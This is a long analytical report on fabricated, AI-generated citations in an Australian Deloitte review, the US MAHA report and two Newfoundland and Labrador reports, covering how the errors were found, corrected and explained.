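Deloitte cited a second invented title, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*, again at pages 112–115. The DEWR official who checked it took it for Crawford's 2017 book under a wrong title, but Deloitte replaced it with a 2020 collection of essays. Because DEWR and Deloitte matched the reference to different books, it does not identify an intended work and counts as fabricated under Naboulsi's test.

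The table has eight entries for the two titles, but press counts are higher. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI* reports ten references to the first book alone, while Tadros and Karp counted a dozen deleted references to both. The extra ones may be repeated footnotes and entries in the reference lists at the back.

According to *How One Academic Unraveled Deloitte's AI Errors* (Karp, 2025), Rudge was messaging a friend about the report when the book's title stood out as "such a specific and unlikely publication". Rudge worked in the same field and at the same university as Crawford, and would have expected to know of such a book. An official without that background had less reason to be surprised by it.

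### A quotation that no judge wrote

*Amato* ended in November 2019 with consent orders, which a court makes when the parties have agreed on the outcome, so there was no judgment with detailed reasons to quote. The Final Report nevertheless says that "Justice Davis" held, at paragraphs 25 and 26, that "the burden rests on the decision-maker" to be satisfied that a debt is owed, and that the government cannot cut a person's entitlements based on an unsupported assumption.

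Neither the quoted words nor the cited paragraphs exist in the orders. A second quotation was real, but according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025), it came from paragraph 9, not paragraph 30 as Deloitte had written. Footnote 57 cited paragraphs 47 to 50, which cannot exist because the orders have no paragraph 25. Deloitte also gave the wrong case number in three places, using one from 2021, two years after the orders.

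The passage contained an invented quotation and altered versions of the judge's name, case number and paragraph number. It also misdescribed the kind of decision *Amato* was. Rudge told the newspaper that this was worse than inventing academic works, because it misstated the law in advice to the government. That seems right, since an official who relied on the passage would have believed that a federal judge had laid down a rule about evidence, in words the department could quote.

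The officials' table was a poor tool for finding this kind of error because it did not cover the body of the text, where the invented words appeared. The officials did check the footnote to *Amato* and could not find the report of the case.

### A real article under a false title

Deloitte cited Carney's "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State", from a 2024 issue of the *Journal of Social Security Law*. Officials wrote that they could not locate it. The article Carney published in that issue is titled "Automation and conditionality: towards 'virtual' social security?" The citation is altered rather than fabricated, because the author, journal, year and issue still lead to the right article.

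The dispute over the article's content is harder to settle. Deloitte cited it to support a recommendation that DEWR rebuild its software in modules, separate parts that staff can change independently. The journalist objected that Carney argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning too many strict conditions on benefits. Deloitte replied that Carney was criticising inflexible, uniform systems, and that modular software would allow individual treatment and human review.

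Deloitte's answer shows that its recommendation is compatible with Carney's argument, but a source cited for a recommendation has to support it. The firm did not point to any passage in which Carney recommends modular software. Its original reference gave pages 32 to 48, starting from the article's first page, and its corrected one gave no pages, so readers cannot tell which part Deloitte meant. The reference looks altered, and it does not appear to support the claim about modules.

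The article also mattered more than its three entries in the table suggest. Those entries cover ten footnotes (21 to 28, 31 and 32), which appear to be all but two of the footnotes in the chapter that sets out the recommendations.

### Leftover text in a web address

Officials marked footnote 133 "Accurate", but its web address ended with "dewr.gov.au+2" written three times. The string looks like leftover ChatGPT labels for web sources, though nobody has publicly explained it.

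Other explanations fit less well. Someone mistyping an address would not repeat the site's name three times, and a browser does not add such text to a copied address. The officials probably copied the string from the report rather than introducing it by using a chatbot to compile the table, because their entries also contain stray spaces and page numbers, which copying from a PDF often leaves behind. Footnote 121 had a similar string, and in both footnotes the name matched the site in the address. Deloitte (2025) also told Finance that its team had used ChatGPT to complete citations. Together, these facts strongly support the inference.

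Deloitte said it gave the tool a complete list of sources to format. But labels of this kind come from a web search, which suggests that someone also used ChatGPT to look for sources, either during the formatting or earlier.

The address led to a real page, and the string does not make the source false. But the footnote gives the title as "Consultation Outcomes on Mutual Obligation Reform", which does not match the page's title. The page collects material on changes considered for the 2024–25 budget. Unless Deloitte meant a document linked from that page, the officials accepted a wrong title for a page on their own department's site.

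### The replacement sources

From its first letter in August, Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect the report's substance. DEWR's position changed. In a September letter to the firm, which DEWR released, Rishniw wrote that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis and recommendations, but by October a DEWR spokesman was telling Tadros and Karp that the substance remained intact.

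The list of replacements Deloitte sent on 22 August is a good test of its claim. The firm replaced the invented study of Centrelink in all six footnotes with the same chapter, "Laws for Machines and Machine-made Laws", which Crawford wrote with Lyria Bennett Moses and Janina Boughey, and gave no page numbers. The chapter appeared in a 2021 Federation Press book, so it shares an author, year and publisher with the invented work. Perhaps the team had used this chapter and the chatbot had garbled the reference.

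The original page numbers count against that explanation because they run from 45 to 125, a much longer span than a chapter normally fills. If the chatbot invented the page numbers too, little connects the six footnotes to the chapter.

The replacement for the article attributed to Carolyn Adams was even further from the original. Deloitte had cited Adams for lessons from the social security system. It now cited Adams's real article on the office of the Australian Information Commissioner, along with an article by two other scholars. It introduced Adams's article with "Cf", which in legal citation marks a source as a comparison rather than direct support.

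Boughey, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, reviewed the new references to Crawford's work for the Australian Financial Review. Boughey found that the works did not support one of the citations and might support two others only in a general way. The report's statements did not seem to Boughey to come from those works. Crawford agreed, and was not convinced that Deloitte had simply cited the wrong publications.

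Their objection is that a citation should tell readers where the writer got a claim, as well as where to check it. A source found afterwards can help with checking, but the writer cannot have based the claim on it. The search is also likely to be one-sided, because a person looking for support for a finished sentence has little reason to keep a source that contradicts it. The objection does not apply if the writer used a real work and only the reference was wrong, which may be what happened with Carney's article. Deloitte has offered no evidence that this happened with the six references to the invented book attributed to Crawford.

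### Which parts of the report depended on the citations

Deloitte asserts in its letters that the findings stand but doesn't explain why, so the explanation has to come from its account of its method. The September version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) describes an analysis of documents, interviews, process maps and the software's code. A literature review ran "in parallel" to identify accepted principles for designing such systems. On this account, the technical findings would stand without the academic footnotes.

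Deloitte is right as far as the central findings go, because they don't depend on Crawford, Adams or Carney. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had asked whether the rules in its software could be traced back to law and policy, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). Deloitte answered from the department's own files, which listed more than 370 rules without consistently linking them to legislation. It took the number of people harmed by three known faults, at least 1,326, from a public statement by the department's secretary.

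These are also the findings that outsiders find hardest to check. The files and interview records are not public, and officials marked references to them "Accurate" because DEWR or Deloitte held copies. Readers have to trust that the firm described them correctly. The false citations, including a non-existent book cited in six places, do not show that any technical finding is wrong, but they give readers less reason to trust the firm's descriptions.

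The critics are right that the legal error was substantive. Deloitte said it was not giving legal advice, but it used *Amato* to explain what the law requires of officials, and the words it relied on were not in the court's orders. Correcting the error meant rewriting part of the text.

They are also right about the literature review. The original June version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) lists a review of academic literature among the six kinds of evidence behind its findings, and gives two works as examples. One is the invented study of Centrelink, and the other is the Carney article that the Final Report places in a different journal. Deloitte may have read plenty of other works, but nobody can have reviewed the invented study. The footnote supported a statement about how Deloitte had worked, so correcting the footnote does not make the original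 statement true.

Deloitte had found code full of hasty fixes and rules written directly into the software, and an engineer could recommend a modular design on that basis without reading Carney. But ten footnotes to one article made the recommendation look as though it also had academic backing, and Deloitte has not shown that it did.

The comparison with other countries needed outside sources more than any other part of the report. It also drew attention when Brookes led *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier* with Deloitte's view that the Australian scheme is unusually punitive. Most of the foreign sources near the end of the Final Report exist. Officials found works on Denmark, the Netherlands, Britain and New Zealand, but not the article on Sweden by Tomas Berglund and Renate Minas. They did not record whether the works they found support what Deloitte claimed.

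*Deloitte AI Scandal* (Karp, 2025) reported that the September version contained new citation errors, and that two academics questioned the relevance of their own works cited in it. In June, Deloitte had written that it had not independently verified information from DEWR. In September, it extended this disclaimer to "academic and non-academic literature" and interviews with experts. Deloitte may have meant only that it had not tested other people's research, but the wording could also cover a failure to check that the cited works exist.

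The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) replaced the Final Report again on 3 February 2026. Its download page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), gives the reason as "to address identified corrections" but does not list the corrections.

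## Evidence from the text alone: the US Make America Healthy Again report

In Australia, Deloitte eventually admitted in writing that its staff had used AI on the citations. Nobody in the US government has admitted the same about the report on children's health the White House published in May 2025, and officials have released neither its drafts nor any correspondence about its references. The evidence of AI use comes from the text: 522 footnotes, a few strings left over from a chatbot, and the differences between the versions the White House put online in the first week.

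### An assessment due in 100 days

President Donald Trump ordered the report on 13 February 2025, when he created the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission. *Establishing the President's Make America Healthy Again Commission* (2025), the order as published in the Federal Register, makes the secretary of health and human services the commission's chair and the president's assistant for domestic policy its executive director. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Vincent Haley held those posts.

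Trump gave the commission 100 days to submit an assessment of chronic disease in children and 180 days to submit a strategy. The assessment had to cover ten tasks, including comparing American children with those in other countries, judging the threat from medicines, food ingredients and chemicals with "rigorous and transparent data", and evaluating existing federal programmes. Kennedy could seek expert advice but did not have to.

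The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the result on 22 May. HHS's *MAHA Commission Unveils Landmark Report Exposing Root Causes of Childhood Chronic Disease* (2025) points out that only 98 days had passed since the order.

The MAHA Commission's *The MAHA Report* (2025) blames children's poor health on diet, chemicals, inactivity and stress, and too much medicine. It lists 14 commission members, including the agriculture secretary, the White House budget director and the heads of the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, but does not name an author. Officials this senior rarely write footnotes, so the list gives little idea of who wrote the ones in this report.

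One 68-page copy of the report is stamped "DRAFT-DELIBERATIVE-PREDECISIONAL", a label that US agencies put on internal papers before a decision. This may be the version the public first saw, since Medical Economics (2025) described the document published on 22 May as a 68-page draft. Someone may have forgotten to remove the stamp, but no released record shows that anyone approved a different, final text before publication.

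### Seven studies that do not exist

A week later, on 29 May, Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto of the Washington news outlet NOTUS showed in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* that some of the cited research was fictitious. They searched for titles, looked through journals' contents pages, tried the links and wrote to people named as authors. They found seven sources that did not appear to exist and dozens of smaller errors, such as broken links and wrong issue numbers.

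Seven is probably a minimum, because officials later replaced other references that NOTUS had not questioned. Seven is also a small share of the 522 references, so a small spot check could easily have missed all of them.

The report claimed that 20–25% of adolescents reported symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% reported symptoms of depression. For this claim, footnote 370 cited a 2022 article in *JAMA Pediatrics* by the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes and two co-authors. Keyes told NOTUS that her group had done research on the topic but had not published a paper with that title, in that journal, with those co-authors. The cited issue of the journal contained no such article.

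Footnote 420 cited "Overprescribing of Oral Corticosteroids for Children With Asthma", supposedly by the lung specialist Harold Farber and three others. The commission used it to claim that an estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases "are overprescribed". Farber denied writing the paper or ever working with the other people listed, and a search for its title led only to the MAHA report.

Of the four references that NOTUS described in detail, this one is the closest to an altered citation. Farber published an article on the subject in *Pediatrics* in 2017, with different co-authors, according to The Washington Post's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. A reader who knew his work might have guessed which article the commission meant, but Farber told NOTUS that his real study could not support the claim. It covered one Texas insurance plan for low-income people, with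 data from 2011 to 2015.

The last two footnotes, 521 and 522, cited studies of drug advertising aimed at the public. One was supposedly by M. B. Shah and others in *Pediatrics* in 2008, and the other by the psychiatrist Robert Findling and others in a 2009 issue of a child psychopharmacology journal. Neither journal lists the article. Findling's university confirmed that he had not written the article attributed to him, and NOTUS could not find an ADHD researcher who matched Shah.

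These two citations are hard to explain as formatting accidents, because the commission also described the studies' results, and a chatbot asked only to tidy a footnote would not be expected to write those descriptions. The commission introduced the papers as "two specific studies on children" and wrote that the first had found advertisements using vague symptom lists that include typical childhood behaviour. The advertisements supposedly led parents to overestimate how common ADHD is and to ask for drugs inappropriately. The second had supposedly found much the same for antidepressants and teenagers.

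A language model most likely supplied both the findings and the references during research or drafting, well before the final formatting. It is also possible that the drafter summarised two real articles correctly and a chatbot garbled the references later. But officials correcting the report would then ideally have restored the real articles, and they substituted a newspaper story and a study of prescribing trends. The corrections took only hours, though, and whoever made them may not have known what the drafter had read.

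### Errors visible without opening a source

It would have taken an expert, or at least a patient reader, to find many of the unsupported citations. The commission cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that psychotherapy works as well as drugs in the short term and perhaps better in the long term. Joanne McKenzie, the review's statistician, told NOTUS that it had compared antidepressants with one another and with a placebo, and had not included psychotherapy. Mariana Figueiro described a similar problem with the citation of her study on computer screens and melatonin, a hormone that helps regulate sleep. The commission had cited the study for a claim about children, but its subjects were college students, and the footnote named the wrong journal.

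Anyone who read the report closely could have seen other faults. In one chapter, the commission wrote that stimulant prescriptions for ADHD rose 250% between 2006 and 2016. In another, it cited the same article but wrote that they doubled. The commission also cited McKenzie's review a second time, for the small benefit of antidepressants in children, and this time correctly described the kind of comparison the review made. It seems likely that different people or chatbot sessions produced these chapters and that nobody compared them afterwards.

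One page on recess and physical education has two such faults. Footnotes 337 and 338 give the same title, journal and year but different authors and page numbers. Footnotes 340 and 343 cite the same U.S. News & World Report article but name different authors, Spiegel and Mlynek. The Post found that Kate Rix had written it and that neither Spiegel nor Mlynek appeared to be a reporter at U.S. News. A copy editor with no knowledge of paediatrics could have queried both pairs of footnotes.

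In footnote 425, the commission says it calculated how much more ADHD medication American children receive than British and Japanese children "from references 391, 399, and 400". In the 68-page copy, those footnotes concern government pressure on social media companies and the benefits of time in nature. The British and Japanese studies are in footnotes 423 and 424, 24 places after 399 and 400. Someone had apparently inserted about two dozen footnotes earlier in the document, and nobody updated the reference numbers in footnote 425.

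The Post's reporters reviewed the references as a set and found that at least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once. Nearly half of the footnotes included a link, and at least 21 of those links were dead. Neither figure is strong evidence of AI use, because a report that gives a full reference in every footnote will repeat some of them, and web pages disappear.

### What an "oaicite" string proves

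Two footnotes contain better evidence. The web address in footnote 2, on the first page with footnotes, ends with the words "contentReference" and "oaicite" and the number 3. Footnote 134 has the same words with the number 7. These strings are chatbot residue, which is text copied along with a chatbot's answer. The stray text in two of Deloitte's web addresses probably got there the same way. ChatGPT uses such markers as placeholders for sources, and its interface normally turns them into clickable links.

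The Post called "oaicite" a definitive sign that someone had used AI to collect the research. This is nearly right for those two references, since nobody would type such a string by accident or find it in a publisher's URL. ChatGPT produced the references, and someone copied them. Because the strings include the numbers 3 and 7, each reference probably came from an answer with several sources, so other footnotes may have come from the same answers without containing the string.

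But both marked sources are real. The first is a Commonwealth Fund comparison of national health systems, and the second is a New York Times article about European baby formula. None of the four false references that NOTUS described has a marker. The markers show that someone used ChatGPT on the references, and the false references look like the kind that language models invent, but nothing in the text directly shows that ChatGPT produced them. They may have come from a different request, perhaps one in which the chatbot did not search the web.

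The strings also don't show who copied the answer or whether ChatGPT wrote any of the report's argument. The person could have been an official at HHS, someone in the White House or an outside adviser who sent in a memo, and they could have asked ChatGPT only for a source for a sentence that was already written.

Footnotes 366 and 413 contain weaker evidence of chatbot use. In each, two web addresses run together with stray brackets between them, as happens when Markdown links lose their formatting. Chatbots write links in Markdown, but so do programmers and some note-taking software, so the brackets alone would prove little.

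### Corrections within hours

Officials had begun correcting the references before NOTUS published its story. NOTUS found that the White House website had hosted a version of the report earlier that week whose file name included "WH", "DPC" and the dates 24, 26 and 27 May. "DPC" probably stands for the Domestic Policy Council, the White House office that Haley ran. Notes inside five of the citations recorded changes made on Tuesday 27 May, such as repaired links and corrected author names.

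One or more people had therefore checked at least some references in the five days after publication, but they missed all seven non-existent sources and the string in footnote 2. NOTUS was contacting authors that week and had asked HHS for comment, so its questions may have prompted the check.

Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, told Law360 that either nobody had checked the report or its checkers had not known what they were doing. Tuesday's edits suggest a more ordinary failure, at least after publication. As in Australia, someone tested links and tidied details but did not check whether each work existed.

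On Thursday afternoon, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the report had "some formatting issues" that did not negate its substance. Officials were already replacing the file. Copies saved by the Internet Archive show that the first batch of corrections went online between 10:15 a.m. and 3:28 p.m. The Post placed the removal of one "oaicite" string and the notes about corrected links between 1 p.m. and 2:30 p.m. Officials removed the string in the baby formula reference that evening and kept editing into the night.

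Officials replaced all seven non-existent sources within hours, two with real studies by the same authors and five with entirely different references, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Has Been Updated to Replace Citations That Didn’t Exist*. They replaced the supposed article by Keyes with a KFF Health News story on a similar topic, and the two advertising studies with a 2013 New York Times article about ADHD drugs and a 2006 study of trends in adolescents' use of psychiatric medicines.

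The administration's description of the errors as formatting problems fits some of them, such as a wrong issue number, but not the citations of studies that were never written. The changes also went beyond formatting, since Tuquero found that officials had reworded some of the claims that the false citations supported. In the sentence on asthma, for example, they removed the estimate of 25–40% and referred instead to "evidence of overprescription" for mild cases, citing Farber's real study. Farber still objected, because the study covered one insurance plan in Texas and the sentence implied a national pattern. He thinks doctors prescribe too much to some children with asthma and too little to others.

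By the time NOTUS compared the versions, officials had edited or replaced at least 18 citations, and some of the new ones also had errors. For the claim about psychotherapy, they had replaced McKenzie's review with an overview by the Dutch psychologist Pim Cuijpers. Cuijpers told NOTUS that his research concerned adults and could not be used for adolescents, because treatments for depression work differently in the two groups. He added that the commission had left out the relevant finding that therapy and antidepressants together work better than either alone. In his view, there was no evidence that psychotherapy is more effective than antidepressants in adolescents.

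Officials had now supported the same sentence with two real works, and a researcher behind each had said that the work did not fit the claim. This suggests that officials kept the claim and looked for a source to attach to it. They likewise gave footnote 337 the correct details for a real article on school recess, but that article compares the classroom behaviour of eight- and nine-year-olds with and without daily recess. The commission cited it as evidence that recess has declined since the 1970s, which it does not show.

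The White House also stopped recording its changes, noting some in Tuesday's version but none in Thursday's versions. David Michaels, an epidemiologist, told NOTUS that scientific journals note corrections as a basic practice. Without the archived copies and the reporters' comparisons, a reader who opened the file on Friday would not have known that the seven references had ever been there.

### Who wrote and approved the report

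Accounts of who drafted the report are vague. The Post attributed it to the commission's members. *Draft of new 'MAHA' report suggests RFK Jr. won't target pesticides* (McDuffie, 2025) attributed it to officials in the White House and several agencies, including HHS. When reporters asked Leavitt about the false citations, she expressed confidence in "Secretary Kennedy and his team at HHS", which seemed to place the work in his department. Yet the White House hosted the file, and the file name suggests that its domestic policy staff edited it.

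The most specific evidence came out in September 2025, through a US Freedom of Information Act request. *Industry lobbyists stacked MAHA team* (Borst, 2025), an E&E News article, uses the released documents to describe a White House team that worked on aligning priorities for the report. The documents include a log of meeting invitations sent to Nancy Beck, who runs the Environmental Protection Agency's chemicals office and once lobbied the agency for the chemical industry. According to the log, Beck was one of a handful of political appointees due to meet after hours to develop the report.

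Borst was concerned about industry influence, since the commission itself had criticised "corporate capture" of regulators. As evidence about the citations, the log shows only that the White House had invited at least one senior official from outside HHS to help. It does not show whether Beck attended, read a full draft or saw the footnotes. The public record does not show which agencies received complete drafts, or whether their scientists had a chance to comment.

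Trump's order required the commission to submit the assessment to the president "through the Chair and the Executive Director", so Kennedy and Haley were formally the last to review it before it reached him. But no released document shows that either man approved it or that the members voted on it.

At a House hearing on 24 June 2025, Representative Raul Ruiz, a Democrat from California, asked Kennedy whether he had read the report and checked its sources before publication, according to PBS News. Kennedy confirmed that he had not fact-checked it, according to The Independent's *RFK Jr defends MAHA report with citations from fake sources*. Manto reported that Kennedy did not answer when Ruiz asked how such errors could happen under his leadership.

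Nobody would expect a cabinet secretary to look up 522 footnotes himself, so it would have been more useful to learn whom he relied on to do it. Leavitt said she could not comment on whether HHS had used AI, and HHS did not answer the question either. No released record found so far shows who used AI on the report, or at which step.

### The rules on information quality and peer review

US agencies already had rules that could have covered the report. In the Information Quality Act of 2000, Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidelines on the quality, objectivity, utility and integrity of the information that agencies publish. OMB's 2002 guidelines require agencies to review information before releasing it and to let affected people request corrections. For "influential" scientific information, agencies must also disclose enough about their data and methods for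 qualified outsiders to reproduce the results. For a review of published research, this means that outsiders must at least be able to find the publications.

OMB added the peer-review rules in 2005. Agencies must have influential scientific information reviewed by qualified specialists before they publish it. Information counts as influential if it is likely to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private-sector decisions. Stricter rules apply to "highly influential" assessments, including those that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year and those that are novel, controversial or of significant interest to several agencies. For these, reviewers should normally come from outside the agency, and the agency must publish their report and its own response. An agency head can waive the requirements for a compelling reason.

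The MAHA report seems to fit the stricter category because it assesses a body of research, several agencies took part, and the commission called it a "clear, evidence-based foundation" for policy changes. The main doubt is whether the commission legally counts as an agency. The rules plainly bind HHS, but the White House published the report for the commission, which advises the president.

There is no sign that anyone applied them. No review plan, list of reviewers or reviewers' report for the assessment has come to light, and the officials who defended it in May did not mention a peer review or a waiver. Such a review often takes months, and the commission had 100 days for the whole task. On 23 May, the day after the release, Trump signed a separate order on "gold standard science" that includes unbiased peer review among its principles, and the following week officials were correcting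 the assessment's footnotes.

Peer reviewers might still have missed the false references, since OMB's list of what reviewers evaluate does not include references. But specialists in child psychiatry and asthma would probably have read the chapters. They would have had a fair chance of noticing an unfamiliar study attributed to a colleague, as Rudge did in Australia, and a better chance of objecting to the claims about psychotherapy and steroids. The published reviews would also have shown later readers who had reviewed which parts.

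### Requests for the drafts, and the second report

Stephen Lynch, then the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, asked Kennedy on 2 June to provide the missing records by 16 June. In a letter published by House Oversight Democrats (2025), he requested all drafts, a detailed account of how officials had used AI, and a list of every change since publication with its date, time and reason. He also asked how officials had chosen and reviewed the studies, and what job title and role each person involved in the drafting held. Full answers would have settled most of the open questions.

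The day after the deadline, a second group, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025), sent Kennedy another letter about the errors. Both groups belonged to the minority party, so they could not issue a subpoena without Republican support. As far as the public record shows, HHS had not supplied the drafts or the list of drafters by December 2026.

The day after the MAHA report came out, the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued HHS for Kennedy's calendar and documents about the government's dietary advice, as it announced in *Lawsuit Seeks Info on RFK Jr.’s Calendar, Records on Dietary Guidelines* (2025). The lawsuit did not ask for drafts of the MAHA report and has not produced any. The calendar could at most show whom Kennedy met while others were writing the report.

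The commission's second report, the strategy, was due in mid-August and came out in September 2025. According to a headline in The Daily Beast, the White House had delayed it to avoid repeating the errors of the first. The White House also seems to have shown a draft to outsiders this time, but they were industry representatives, according to Hollan, who relied on a report in Politico.

Those readers had different interests from a fact-checker's. Farm groups had complained about "erroneous representations" in the May report, and the September strategy was gentler on the food industry, according to Scientific American's *A ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Goes Easy on the Food Industry*. Peter Lurie of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, told the magazine that the strategy did not differ much from the leaked drafts. None of these accounts describes a new procedure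 for checking references, so it is unknown whether officials checked the strategy any differently.

A court case a year later suggests that HHS had not solved the problem across the department. On 1 September 2026, in a dispute over grants for preventing teenage pregnancy, federal judge Christopher Cooper criticised HHS over AI-generated references to nonexistent studies. Press accounts differ on where the references appeared. Raw Story's *Judge humiliates RFK Jr. over filing loaded with AI-generated studies* (2026) places them in a legal filing, while Geigner's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) places them in the department's calls for grant applications.

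## Conflicting accounts: two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

In 2025, the government of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published two reports with fabricated citations. One was the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and colleges written by a team led by two university professors. The other was a staffing plan for the health service, which the government had bought from Deloitte's Canadian firm. No US official has publicly explained how the false references got into the MAHA report, but almost everyone involved in these two reports offered an explanation, and the explanations conflict.

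Journalists exposed the errors in the accord on 12 September and those in the health plan on 22 November. Between those dates, the Liberals, who had commissioned both reports, lost power to the Progressive Conservatives. The new ministers had to answer for work they had not ordered and had little reason to protect the Liberals who ordered it.

### A film that exists only in a style guide

Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, professors of education at Memorial University, co-chaired Education Accord NL and spent 18 months on it. Goodnough credited "deep collaboration" in the press release that accompanied the accord on 28 August, the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025). The accord had 418 pages, 110 recommendations and about 450 citations, according to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025). One recommendation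 was to teach students and teachers about AI, including its ethics. The project cost more than C$755,000, according to *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal* in The Independent, a news site that covers the province and is unrelated to the British one.

Two weeks after the release, the public broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the articles and documents cited in the accord did not exist. Sarah Martin, a political scientist at Memorial, had spent days going through the accord, according to extracts from the CBC story in Price's *Canada* (2025). A much shorter check might have revealed the problem, since someone who looked up 20 of the 450 references at random would have had an even chance of finding one of the 15.

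The oddest of them was *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly a 2008 film from the National Film Board, Canada's public film producer. A spokesperson for the board told the CBC that there is no such film. The exact citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide, which uses made-up works to show students how to format a bibliography. The guide's first page has a warning that many of its citations are fictitious.

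A language model usually invents a reference by combining likely parts, but this one was copied whole into the accord from the guide, whose compilers had made it up for teaching. A model could have copied it, since style guides are on the web and models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. A model asked for a source on children's play might well give the entry and leave out the warning. A person could also have copied it, by pasting the sample into a long reference list as a pattern for citing films and then forgetting to delete it.

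If a person left the film in from a template, it would probably appear in the reference list without any sentence relying on it. The press accounts do not make clear whether that was the case. A forgotten template also cannot explain the other 14 or more false references unless they too came from a guide, and the CBC's reporters traced only the film to one. Martin told them she couldn't imagine an explanation other than AI for the references she could not find. Aaron Tucker, a colleague at Memorial who studies the history of AI in Canada, told The Independent that he could not say definitively that anyone had used it.

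### Four statements about the accord

The people responsible for the accord made four main statements about where the false citations came from:

| Date (2025) | Who | Where the errors arose | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Bernard Davis, Liberal education minister | Did not know | "Absolutely not" |
| About 12 September | Burke and Goodnough | Final editing and formatting | Did not say |
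| 15 September | Burke and Goodnough | Assumed to be in government, after they had submitted the text | Did not say |
| 29 November | Education department, under the new government | Did not say | Yes |

Davis's denial is the weakest of these. VOCM, a local radio station, reported that he told reporters it was "preposterous" to think someone would ask a chatbot for an entire accord with 450 citations. But the false references suggested only that someone had used AI on the references. Davis also admitted that he did not yet know how the errors had happened, so he could hardly rule out AI. In another VOCM report, he was unsure whether people had made the mistakes or whether they had some other cause.

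The co-chairs' two statements can both be true if government staff did the final editing. In the first, which VOCM summarised, they attributed the errors to "the final editing and formatting process" without saying who had carried it out. Three days later they told the CBC that they did not know where the errors had been made and could "only assume that it happened with the government". That assumption comes from the two people with most to lose if the errors were in their own manuscript, and they did not publish the manuscript to support it.

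In their first statement, Burke and Goodnough also insisted that they had co-authored the accord themselves, "with significant written input" from the heads and members of its committees and from its advisory groups. A committee member could therefore have sent in a section with references from a chatbot, and the co-chairs could have passed it on in good faith. In that case, they would be wrongly blaming the government without knowing it.

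The strongest statement came from the department on 29 November, when a spokesperson called the "inaccurate citations and references generated by AI" unacceptable and promised strict review of "any application of AI within government". The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* took this as a hint that the government was to blame. Months later, the site's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* said the department had appeared to corroborate the co-chairs' account.

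That reading depends heavily on the words "within government". The premier's office had used the same sentence a few days earlier in an email quoted in CTV News' *NL government pledges strict review on AI use*, when reporters were asking about the health plan written by Deloitte, a private firm. Mike Goosney, the minister for government services, used it too. The sentence looks like a stock line that officials used in response to any question about AI. The department admitted that AI had generated the citations, contradicting Davis, but it did not disclose how it knew or who had used the tool.

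### When a text changes after its authors have approved it

If co-chairs Burke and Goodnough are right, the accord failed differently from the Australian report, because they approved one text and the government published another under their names.

After the authors finish, nobody who handles the text is likely to recognise a wrong reference. An official who tidies the reference list at that stage may treat the job as formatting, as Deloitte's staff did in Australia. A colleague who sees two professors' names on the cover will assume that the professors checked the references, and will therefore trust material that the professors have never seen.

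Academic journals guard against this by sending authors the final pages before publication. A government department could do the same, or use a word processor's comparison function to list every difference between the submitted file and the final one. At least 15 new or altered references would stand out. There is no public evidence that anyone made such a comparison before 28 August, when the co-chairs helped unveil the accord. They may have had no reason to reread its bibliography.

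The same comparison would also largely settle the dispute, because it would show whether the false references came from the co-chairs or their contributors, or replaced real works after the co-chairs submitted the file. Tony Wakeham, the Progressive Conservative leader, promised the teachers' association that his government would publish the original accord, "not an edited version prepared by the government". He became premier in October 2025, but the original does not seem to have been published.

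Without that file, the evidence is circumstantial. Josh Lepawsky, a former president of Memorial's faculty association who resigned from the accord's advisory board in January 2025, told VOCM that the government had more or less decided in advance on certain things it wanted in the report. That makes late editing by officials more plausible. But Lepawsky left about seven months before publication and was talking about the accord's conclusions, not its references.

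James LeBlanc, a physicist at Memorial who went through the accord after the CBC story, expected its most basic statements to have many references but found that some had only one, which was false. This is harder to explain as a late formatting accident. An editor's chatbot could have garbled a real reference in each of those places, but it is at least as likely that the statements originally had no source and that somebody on the team or in the department asked a chatbot to supply one.

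The slow corrections suggest the same thing. On 12 September Davis expected to have the errors fixed by the end of the day. That would have been realistic if the manuscript had contained the right references, because staff could have copied them back. Instead the department took the accord offline. In October it expected to finish the update "in the coming weeks", and in November it promised a new version in the new year. But the change of government may account for part of the delay, and checking all 450 references takes longer than replacing 15.

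The department hired Brack and Brine, a research and editing firm in Labrador, to do that full check. As far as the public record shows, neither the corrected accord nor the firm's findings had come out by December 2026, so it is unclear how many false citations there were beyond the first 15, or whether all the real works cited support the claims attached to them.

Paul Dinn, then an opposition member, asked on the day the story broke whether the government was "just taking the citations out" or going back to the passages that relied on them. He later became education minister and was then responsible for answering that question.

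### Deloitte's plan for the health workforce

The province's other report was meant to guide ten years of hiring in a health service short of nurses and doctors. The government asked for bids in March 2022 and awarded Deloitte the contract a year later for C$1.1 million, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023). Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors* reports that the province had paid C$1,598,485 by March 2025. The health department published the 526-page plan that May, so the province had paid in full two months before outside readers could check the references. No one reported a false reference until eight months after the province had paid. The public record does not name the official who accepted the work.

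The Independent found at least four citations of papers that did not exist or appeared not to. Its reporter, Justin Brake, described his simple checks in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*. He searched academic databases and a journal's website, followed a link, and wrote to researchers whom Deloitte had named as authors.

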